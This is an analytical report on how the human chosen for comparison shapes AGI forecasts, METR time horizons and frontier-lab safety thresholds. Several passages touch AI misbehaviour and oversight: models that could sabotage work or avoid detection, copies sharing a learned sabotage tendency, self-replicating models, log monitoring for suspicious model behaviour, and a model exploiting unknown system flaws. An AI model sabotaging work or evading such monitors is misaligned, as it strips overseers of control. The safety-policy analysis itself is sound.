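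The traditional objection to training a model after every conversation is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what a network already knew. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, this problem is just as inevitable in modern language models as in the tiny networks where researchers first saw it.

The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen disagrees in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026). He points out that larger models forget less, especially after broad pretraining, and that developers train language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the previous one. His argument is strong for large training runs, where developers choose and mix the data, but weaker for thousands of small updates based on whatever users say.

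Lampinen sees cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next one easier, as the main unsolved problem. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns another one faster, and may understand the old ones better as a result. Models can often learn a task well from their context, but no general method exists for carrying that learning forward to later tasks.

The mathematician's advantage is near transfer, which the human evidence supports. Lampinen also observes that models do not learn entirely new domains as efficiently as one might hope after training on so many tasks. Adults don't either, because far transfer is weak. Models therefore fall short of a realistic human learner in improving steadily within a field over months and years, but not in carrying learning into any field.

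### Whether notes can replace lasting learning

Some researchers think a model can learn on the job without changing its weights. It could keep notes, hold a long record in its context, or search stored documents for relevant information, which is called retrieval. Transformer reports that Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI wrote in his newsletter that simply scaling up current systems would produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it".

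*Learn2Play Bench* gives this view some support. The model Kimi K3's scores rose by 16.9 points from early to late attempts when it had the full record of earlier attempts in its context, but by only 0.3 points when it started each attempt without that record. The weights were identical in both cases, so the larger gain came from the record.

Kimi K3 also did better with full records than with four methods that condensed experience into lessons or procedures. Patel similarly complained that the coding tool Claude Code sometimes undid a hard-won improvement after summarizing a session, because the summary left out the reason for the change. In one run of the gem game with Opus 5, a summary turned a single failure into a rule against combinations the agent had never tried.

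An AI system can't keep a full record of its experience forever. Transformer puts the longest context windows, the amount of text a model can consider at once, at one to two million tokens. An AI employee taking in text at the rate people take in conversation would fill two million tokens in about seven weeks, so it would have to select or condense its experience long before the end of its first six months.

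Saving information that doesn't fit in the context window to files helps, but may not fully make up for a shorter window. On 42 *EdgeBench* tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a window of one million tokens than with one of 200,000, although it could save files in both cases.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents that store lessons from earlier feedback while their weights stay frozen. The model Mistral Large passed one task on three of four attempts with stored lessons, but failed every attempt without them. Both Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 failed several other tasks every time, with or without stored lessons. Storing lessons can preserve what an agent has worked out, but it doesn't help much if the agent never finds a solution.

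Lampinen leaves the question open. Notes and retrieval might be enough if developers also periodically trained the most useful lessons into the weights, and the main obstacle may be expense. Alternatively, models may need to lose the sharp boundary between context and weights, which has no clear equivalent in the brain.

### Models that change after release

Several groups have begun to train agents while people use them. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that stores an agent's experiences and trains on them repeatedly in the background. On an adversarial task, updating the weights helped more with later scenarios than in-context learning did, and caused less forgetting. This contradicts the common assumption that storing memories as notes is safer than training on them, but the result comes from a single task.

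An agent also has to decide what feedback means. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that the same remark can call for different changes in different situations, or for no lasting change. If a client says that a report is too long, a new employee has to work out whether this applies only to that report, to all work for that client, or to everything they write. A model that guesses wrong and changes its weights may shorten reports for people who wanted the detail.

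*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a strict test in which researchers train a model on 20 facts, one at a time, and use new questions to check whether it can still use the earlier ones. They compare it with the original model, which gets the relevant fact in its prompt. This is the right comparison because changing the weights is hardly worthwhile if putting the fact in the prompt works just as well.

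Even a reliable method for updating released models would create a problem for companies. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of an update is the loss of the model's certification, not the computing time. Benchmark results, safety reviews and integration tests all apply to one particular set of weights. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file. A surgeon, by contrast, can learn a new technique without requalifying from the beginning. Some of the gap between workers and models therefore comes from rules and the burden of retesting, which better learning methods alone won't remove.

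*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning through weight updates may be closer than most people assume. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was more cautious in Transformer's article. He said that to learn as people do, a system would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and add what it learned without overwriting what it already knew. No one had yet demonstrated a system that could do all this.

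### A new employee as the comparison

Patel's test for learning on the job is whether an AI video editor would understand his preferences after six months as well as a human would. Ordinary employees learn what their manager likes, which customers complain and where the shared files are, so the gap between AI and people remains even when AI is compared with a typical adult instead of the best learner.

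Measuring AI against how people really learn does make the standard easier in other ways. Patel's editors are professionals he chose, and the average new employee may improve more slowly. Adults also forget things and confuse similar procedures. Patel wants an AI that can learn any white-collar job, whereas a human employee only has to learn one. A model that needed ten times as much experience as a person might still be useful, since its developer could copy what it learned to other jobs of the same kind.

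A direct test would put a model and 20 newly hired adults in the same job, with the same manager and the same feedback, and compare their work after a week, a month and six months. Both should be able to keep notes, because people at work do. *Learn2Play Bench* suggests that the model might well start ahead and improve faster over the first few attempts. It is unclear whether the model would still be improving in the sixth month, because the students in that study played each game at most ten times, and *EdgeBench*'s longest runs, which had no human participants, lasted 72 hours.

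## How AGI forecasts depend on the human standard

An AI that works like a capable new employee but never becomes an experienced one could meet one definition of AGI years before any AI meets a different one. Two people could therefore agree about every model released in the next decade and still give different dates for AGI.

### Every task and every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. One question asked when machines could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and another asked the same about every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too, so the two dates should be close together.

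In one survey, the combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, a gap of 69 years. Two earlier surveys, including the one in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had found similar gaps.

| Survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
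| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. People may also have pictured more physical work when asked about occupations, or answered about adoption despite the instructions.

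Respondents may also have pictured a different human, although the survey did not test this. "Every task" suggests separate assignments that a competent stranger could pick up, while "surgeon" suggests someone with years of training who knows the hospital and its patients.

Wording changed the forecasts even within the question about tasks. Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50 percent date 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for set years put it 34 years away.

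Some of the survey's other answers already look far too cautious. The researchers thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI announced its proof for one, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years later. When asked for an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, the researchers most often named ones in computing and mathematics.

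Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events), the public and AI experts all expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is good reason to distrust the later dates. But fast progress in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, is weak evidence about when a robot will be able to wire a new house, which the researchers put 17 years away.

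### What forecasters expect now

By the loosest standards, AGI arrived years ago. Musser mentions a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced it.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a typical person as the standard for what he calls "Minimal AGI". In November 2026 he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

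Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years and says he is "updating nearer and nearer" (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In his proposed "Einstein Test," a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

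Legg and Hassabis may not disagree, because their forecasts use different standards. A typical person could not pass the Einstein Test, and almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it too. If one system reached Legg's standard in 2027 and another reached Hassabis's in 2029, both forecasts would be right. If a system failed the Einstein Test, the result would also be hard to interpret, because the system would have far less text to learn from than today's models do.

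Other forecasters define their standard in more detail. LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI as AI that surpasses the top 10 percent of experts on 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's median forecast for AGI in spring 2026 was 2050.

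A 2019 survey of researchers, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also set its threshold at about 90 percent of tasks but compared machines with "the median human paid to do that task". A translation program would have to beat an average professional translator under the survey's definition and some of the best translators under LEAP's. The survey also allowed different machines to do different tasks.

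A limit on cost can matter as much as which human the AI is compared with. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about 26 times as much per game as the human participants did, so it would fail LEAP's cost condition.

The investor Nathan Benaich, by contrast, predicts "AGI 2027" in his *State of AI Report 2026* without defining the term. Lee points out that none of the report's other eight predictions has this problem. Benaich grades his predictions each year, so he will have to choose a standard for AGI after he knows what happened.

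The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, avoids the word "AGI" in its main milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Forecast | What the AI must match or beat | Date |
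|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | A typical person | 65% chance before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | The best human researchers, at AI research | 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | By late 2028 or late 2029 |
| 2023 survey | Human workers, at every task | 50% chance by 2047 |
| LEAP | The top 10% of experts, at 90% of non-physical tasks | Median of 2050 |

A higher human standard does not always mean a later date. The AI Futures Project compares AI with the best people in the world and still gives one of the earliest dates, because it makes that comparison in only one field. The table can't show how much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definitions, since different people made the forecasts. To find out, someone would have to ask the same people to forecast a date for each standard.

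### Measuring AI in human hours

Many forecasts draw on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

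The original 170 tasks took people between one second and 30 hours. They included picking out a type of file by its name, which takes three seconds, and speeding up a trading program, which takes eight hours. METR timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience on most of them. It then fitted a curve to each model's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time people take, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance on a half-hour task, 50 percent on a two-hour task and 20 percent on an eight-hour task.

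The human times come only from successful attempts, so the standard leaves out people who failed, as it does on ARC-AGI-3. On the two sets of longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failures lengthens the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling rate changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The choice of human therefore affects a horizon's length much more than its growth rate.

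In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest version, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

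Human times for the longest tasks are less certain. For the previous version, released in January, METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. The latest version adds even longer tasks, also with estimated times.

Multiplying human time by the same factor does not always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some past progress look faster than it was, but it matters less for today's models, whose time horizons are well beyond that range.

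### Newcomers and people who know the code

Kwa and colleagues also tested models on five issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix them. The models did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore treats a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer, rather than for someone who already knows the project.

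This gives a rough idea of how much people gain from learning on the job. If a new employee started at the contractors' speed and reached the maintainers', they could do in one day what first took them between one and nearly four working weeks. A model that forgets each project would not get faster in this way. However, the maintainers may also have been better programmers, and five issues is a tiny sample. Timing the same people in their first week and again after six months would be a better test.

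Even a rough figure shows how much a forecast can depend on the human. If a horizon doubles every *d* months, the time it takes to grow from *h* to *H* is

months = *d* · log₂(*H* / *h*)

Suppose Astra had a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. The target is a month of work, or 167 hours. If a maintainer takes 167 hours, a contractor would take 5 to 18 times as long. In its 2025 paper, METR found that 80 percent horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50 percent ones, so the calculation uses a factor of 5.

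| Who takes a month to do the task | AI succeeds half the time | AI succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| An outside contractor | April 2027 | December 2027 |
| Someone who knows the code | December 2027 to July 2028 | September 2028 to March 2029 |

These dates span almost two years, although they all assume the same model and the same trend. At the 2025 paper's slower doubling rate, they would span nearly four years. The dates for people who know the code may be too late. A contractor who spends months on a project also gets to know its code, which should narrow the gap. All the dates apply only to software tasks with clear measures of success.

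Progress on other work may be slower. METR's latest version includes tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

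*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with figures on how well AI does real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the companies timed tasks by their own experienced staff, the contractor gap could explain a large part of this difference, but probably not all of it. Naam also had to estimate the benchmark horizons from a different index of model ability, so the exact ratios are doubtful.

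His more important finding for forecasts is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. Slower growth delays later milestones more than earlier ones, whereas a fixed gap delays them all by the same amount.

### Whether a lower standard is useful

Legg's standard could give early warning of AI's effects on employment. Many jobs take only weeks or months to learn, so an AI at the level of a typical person could affect them long before it rivals a surgeon. It might not need to be better than people, either. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, but its speed lets him get more done.

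In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd replies that beating randomly chosen people "isn't very interesting", because employers hire specialists. He prefers separate forecasts for abilities with large consequences, such as automating AI research, doing most remote work at the same cost as a skilled person, and making chips and solar panels. Automated AI research could speed up AI development, and might arrive before AI can do most other jobs.

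There is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and the published study is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't check all the evidence. If the estimate is roughly right, AI is speeding up this research while it still falls short of people on some tasks that require judgement. People who wait for an AI that matches a typical person at everything could therefore be warned in time about effects on employment, but too late about effects on AI research.

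## Safety thresholds that compare an AI with a human worker

AI could speed up AI research before it matches a typical person at everything, so developers watch for that ability separately in their safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will handle severe risks.

A capability threshold is a decision made in advance to strengthen safeguards if tests show that a new model has reached a certain level. Some thresholds define that level by comparison with a human worker, and the choice of worker affects how early the stronger safeguards take effect.

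### What happens after a model crosses a threshold

GPT-6 Astra crossed a safety threshold in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the company's first model to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards.

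According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the framework in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

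If AI takes over AI research or dramatically speeds it up, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of how its models behave, and public reports that at least one outside expert reviews. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One is that developers should show that even a malicious chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

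It does promise to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model. Otherwise, crossing this threshold leads to more monitoring, research and disclosure, but does not automatically halt development.

### The humans in the frameworks

In March 2025 Anthropic set two thresholds for AI research. The lower one was "the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work", and the higher one was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that ruling it out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

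The rewrite came two weeks later, and the current policy no longer has an entry-level threshold. The threshold for AI research is now met if a model could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and AI is probably the cause.

The human standard therefore rose from the most junior researcher to the whole research staff, just as models were approaching the junior level. It is reasonable to be suspicious of that timing. In Anthropic's defence, a separate threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work requires only "moderate capacity" for acting independently and deceptively, so some safeguards apply well before a model can replace the staff.

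OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 set the "High" level for AI self-improvement at the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes this wording and argues that the level is not too high, because models below it aren't frightening in this respect. It adds that reaching "High" triggers security controls, but that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to the next level, "Critical".

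The baseline is what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. Fixing the year matters because researchers now use AI all day. Suppose a model released in 2025 made them 50 percent more productive than in 2024, and one released in 2026 raised that gain to 100 percent. Their productivity would have doubled since 2024 but risen by only a third since 2025. If the baseline moved with current practice, the threshold might never be crossed, however much AI had changed the work.

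In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was revising the framework, though OpenAI still used it to rate Astra two weeks later. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added a required review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It also introduced safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. These checks depend on both what a model can do and how widely OpenAI is about to use it.

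OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. A model in the second tier is "broadly equivalent to an expert human" on complex, sustained tasks, and one in the third is "superior to the most expert humans" on most complex projects.

Both tiers also require the model to be good at avoiding detection. Under a literal reading, a model that could reliably hide its actions but was only a mediocre engineer would not reach the second tier. OpenAI applies the definitions less strictly by judging all the evidence together, and says it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it couldn't rule out that it was.

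Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2025, set one level at an AI that could fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. It set another at AI use that had substantially accelerated AI progress.

A whole staff or "any team" includes specialists in many areas, so these standards are closer to the idealized generalist than to any one employee. They make more sense for a model than for a person, because a company could assign copies of the model to different roles. But the model still has to be able to fill every role to meet them.

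### One threshold with three different humans

Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards once an AI "can do the work of an AI researcher". That work includes choosing questions, designing experiments, writing code, interpreting results and explaining them to colleagues. The developer could be comparing the AI with any of at least three humans.

| The AI must match | What the developer would test | When the AI would cross it |
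|---|---|---|
| The best human at every part of the job | Long, open-ended projects, with judges comparing each part with the best work by any researcher | Last |
| A typical new hire on arrival | The tasks that new hires receive in their first week, with the same documents and tools | Probably first |
| That hire after six months | The same job, with the same manager and feedback, for six months | Later than the new-hire standard, unless the AI learns faster than people |

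No researcher would pass the first test, and an AI would not reach the threshold until it was as good at its weakest skill as the best person at that skill.

The new-hire test is much easier to run because a developer already recruits researchers and could record how each one does in the first week. The developer should report the median result and include people who fail, since leaving them out raises the standard, as it does on ARC-AGI-3. METR's comparison with outside contractors, who resemble new hires, suggests that models may already be near this level on well-defined programming tasks. Models do worse on tasks that require research judgement, so a model that passed on programming could still fail at choosing an experiment.

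If the gap between those contractors and the maintainers of METR's code reflects what a hire gains from experience, an AI that did not learn on the job would need another 8 to 15 months of progress at the recent pace to match the experienced hire. This is a rough estimate from a tiny sample, and the delay would be shorter for an AI that improved quickly with feedback.

The six-month test is also slow compared with AI progress. At the same pace, the time horizons of the newest models would roughly triple before the test ended. By the time the developer learned whether a model could keep up with an experienced hire, it would have replaced that model with a better one. The developer could save time by comparing the AI with employees who have already worked there for six months and letting the AI read the records of their projects. That would test what the AI can do with accumulated experience,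 but not how well it learns from its own mistakes.

### Why waiting for a complete researcher can be too late

An AI does not need to do a whole job to change how fast the work gets done. Suppose it can do a share *a* of the work, *k* times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as before. If the tasks follow one after another, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *a* + *a* / *k*)

An AI that did half the work almost instantly would double the speed of research. It would still fail any test that required it to replace a researcher, because people would be doing the other half. A developer whose safety threshold was an AI as good as the best human at everything would get no warning of this speedup.

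*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model does not seem close to replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers. One day after the date on that card, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the policy's threshold by the other route, based on the pace it expected. If the policy had relied only on replacing staff, the threshold would still seem distant.

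Cybersecurity is a simpler case. Astra's low score on office workflows suggests that it can't replace a typical office worker, but it reached OpenAI's highest level for cyberattacks, which don't require skill at office tasks like expense reports. Safety depends on whether a system can do the dangerous task, and a system with uneven abilities may do that task very well.

A threshold can also be too low. Anthropic's first policy raised its safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive independently. In 2024 the company downgraded this threshold to a "checkpoint" that prompts further investigation, because it had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind did not justify the stronger protections. Safeguards also take computing power, and Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent. If a company applies strict measures every time a model matches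 a first-week employee, its staff will soon look for reasons to ignore the threshold.

Anthropic mentions a sensible compromise, which is to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger milder versions of the same safeguards. For example, a model that matches a new hire could trigger detailed logging and a report on how staff use it, while the most expensive security could wait for evidence that research was actually speeding up. I think a new hire is the right comparison for the first threshold, because a false alarm would do little harm and the test takes only a week.

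### Copies, speed and bottlenecks

Comparing an AI with a human worker can mislead even when the human is well chosen. A developer that trains an AI to the level of one new hire can run as many copies as it has computers for, while hiring a person adds only one worker.

Suppose it runs 1,000 copies, each working five times as fast as a person. They run for all 168 hours of the week, while an employee works 40. The total is

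1,000 × 5 × 168 / 40 = 21,000

employees' worth of work. Each copy is only as capable as a new hire, but no company has ever taken on 21,000 new researchers in an afternoon. This is also why the cost in Anthropic's threshold matters. Equal ability at a hundred times a researcher's salary would buy few copies, and equal ability at a hundredth would buy a great many.

Copying also changes the value of learning. Training 200 new hires for six months each takes 100 years of working time, since each has to learn the job separately. An AI might need ten times as much experience as one person, which is five years. If its developer could then copy what it had learned to 200 other instances, the total would be a twentieth of the human one. Under a threshold based on learning rate alone, this AI would count as a very poor learner. The saving is not guaranteed, because models still have trouble retaining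 what they learn at work, but written notes are easy to copy too.

More workers do not always mean proportionally faster research. Experiments take time to run, and copies have to share the computers. The formula above gives an idea of how much this matters, if *k* stands for the combined effect of speed and numbers:

| Share of the work the AI can do | Research speed if the AI does its share 6 times as fast | Research speed if the AI does its share 21,000 times as fast |
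|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 4.8 times | 20 times |
| 100% | 6 times | 21,000 times |

The last figure is unrealistic, because some experiments will always take days. The other rows show why the ability of each copy is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up the work. Running thousands more copies hardly helps when AI can do half the work, but it raises the speedup from about 5 times to 20 when AI can do 95 percent. Two companies with the same model could therefore get very different results, as could one company a year apart.

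Copies also share their weaknesses. Among 1,000 human researchers, someone will probably notice a faulty assumption, but 1,000 copies of one model may all make it. Shared weaknesses reduce what the copies can achieve together, but they also make some risks worse. If a model has learned to sabotage its work, every copy may do so in the same way, whereas 1,000 human workers would rarely all be saboteurs.

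A threshold can describe a dangerous act or situation instead of comparing the AI with a human worker. OpenAI's critical level for cyberattacks specifies what the model can break into. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage depends on how much people rely on a system and what it has access to. A system with broad access can do more damage than a more capable one with little access.

### Measuring the speed-up itself

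Another approach is to measure the outcome that the human comparison was meant to predict. The second route in Anthropic's threshold requires as much progress in one year as would normally take two. If developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their methods 3 times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold per year. Making two years' progress in one would then mean a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

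The speed-up must be measured against the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the speed-up. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because that may not double the rate of progress.

This measure covers copies, speed and bottlenecks in a single number, and nobody has to decide whether the AI resembles a junior researcher or a senior one. But the number is hard to measure. Zinner reports that Anthropic's risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which read the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the report's figures and thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic, however, leaned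 towards thinking it had not. METR's later estimate was also very uncertain, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to show whether the threshold had been crossed.

The evidence also comes late, because the research that produced the new models is finished by the time they score better than the old trend predicted. Anthropic warned in its October filing that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened before.

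To deal with the delay, the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. On that basis, Anthropic met the threshold on November 10, even though it did not think its newest released model had met it. Acting on a forecast is better than waiting for a safety problem to show up in last year's data. But outsiders can't check this forecast, because Anthropic has redacted some of the evidence and does not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

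On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

The July revision of the policy also excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up progress but something else slows it by as much, for example if AI doubles the pace while a chip shortage halves it. The overall pace would stay the same, so the threshold would not be met. Anthropic argues that the trend might then simply continue, and it wants this threshold to mark the start of AI progress that feeds on itself. But if the shortage ended, progress would quickly double before the threshold had triggered the company's safeguards. Reporting AI's contribution separately from the overall pace would reveal this risk earlier.

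Measured outcomes work as thresholds for research because research can speed up gradually, which gives a developer time to react. For weapons, the outcome to measure would be an attack, so thresholds for AI that helps untrained people still depend on what those people could do without it.

Some proposals would turn such measurements into rules. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls for laws that include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning limits on AI systems building ever better successors. OpenAI's leaders have instead suggested limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities, and adjusting the limits as safety improves and people become more capable. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI would judge progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model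 predicts text. Comparing models by perplexity does not require choosing a human to compare them with, but a better score does not show which dangerous tasks a model has learned. The limit itself still refers to human abilities, and the proposal does not specify its exact level.

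## Safety thresholds that depend on what novices can learn

Humans also appear in safety frameworks as people whom an AI might help to do harm. Here the human standard is what the same person could do without the AI, and the improvement the AI provides is called uplift. An AI can provide dangerous uplift without matching a skilled worker. Developers worry most about biological and chemical weapons, where a lack of skill has so far stopped most people who might want to cause harm.

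### The novice in each framework

Anthropic has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to make and use known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A separate threshold covers new weapons and a much more capable user, for which Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses this second threshold if it could replace a world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit.

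OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places a model at its "High" level if it could meaningfully help a "novice", which it defines as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". At the "Critical" level, a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the work itself through connected laboratory equipment.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) instead refers to "low to medium resourced actors", which describes people's resources, not their knowledge. Helen King, a vice president at Google DeepMind, told Axios in July 2026 that the company's models had not reached its critical level (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026).

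| Threshold | Whom the AI might help | What they would have without it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not specified |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team without a top specialist | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | The tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the AI does all the work | Not specified |
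| Google | People with low to medium resources | No generative AI |

These descriptions cover very different learners. A software engineer and a microbiology graduate both have STEM degrees, but far transfer is weak, so the engineer's degree would help little in a laboratory. OpenAI's word "relevant" may exclude the engineer. Google's wording could include a graduate student with years of laboratory practice and very little money. The same model could help one of these people a great deal and another hardly at all.

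### What instructions leave out

Each threshold for novices depends on how far written or spoken guidance can replace hands-on practice. Suppose 25 percent of beginners can find a correct method for a laboratory task, and 10 percent of those who have the method can carry it out. Then 2.5 percent will succeed. An AI that gives everyone the correct method quadruples the success rate to 10 percent. If everyone could already find the method online, the same AI would not change the success rate. To raise it above 10 percent, the AI would have to improve people's hands-on skill.

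Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to pass on in words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognize a friend's face, for example, without being able to explain how.

The instructions for a laboratory pipette, a hand-held tool for measuring tiny amounts of liquid, fit on a card, but a beginner who releases the plunger too quickly or holds the tip at the wrong depth will get a different amount each time. In a 2025 trial of laboratory beginners, participants had to measure out a series of dye samples to within 5 percent. So few succeeded at first that on the second day the researchers let people with errors of up to 10 percent move on to the next tasks.

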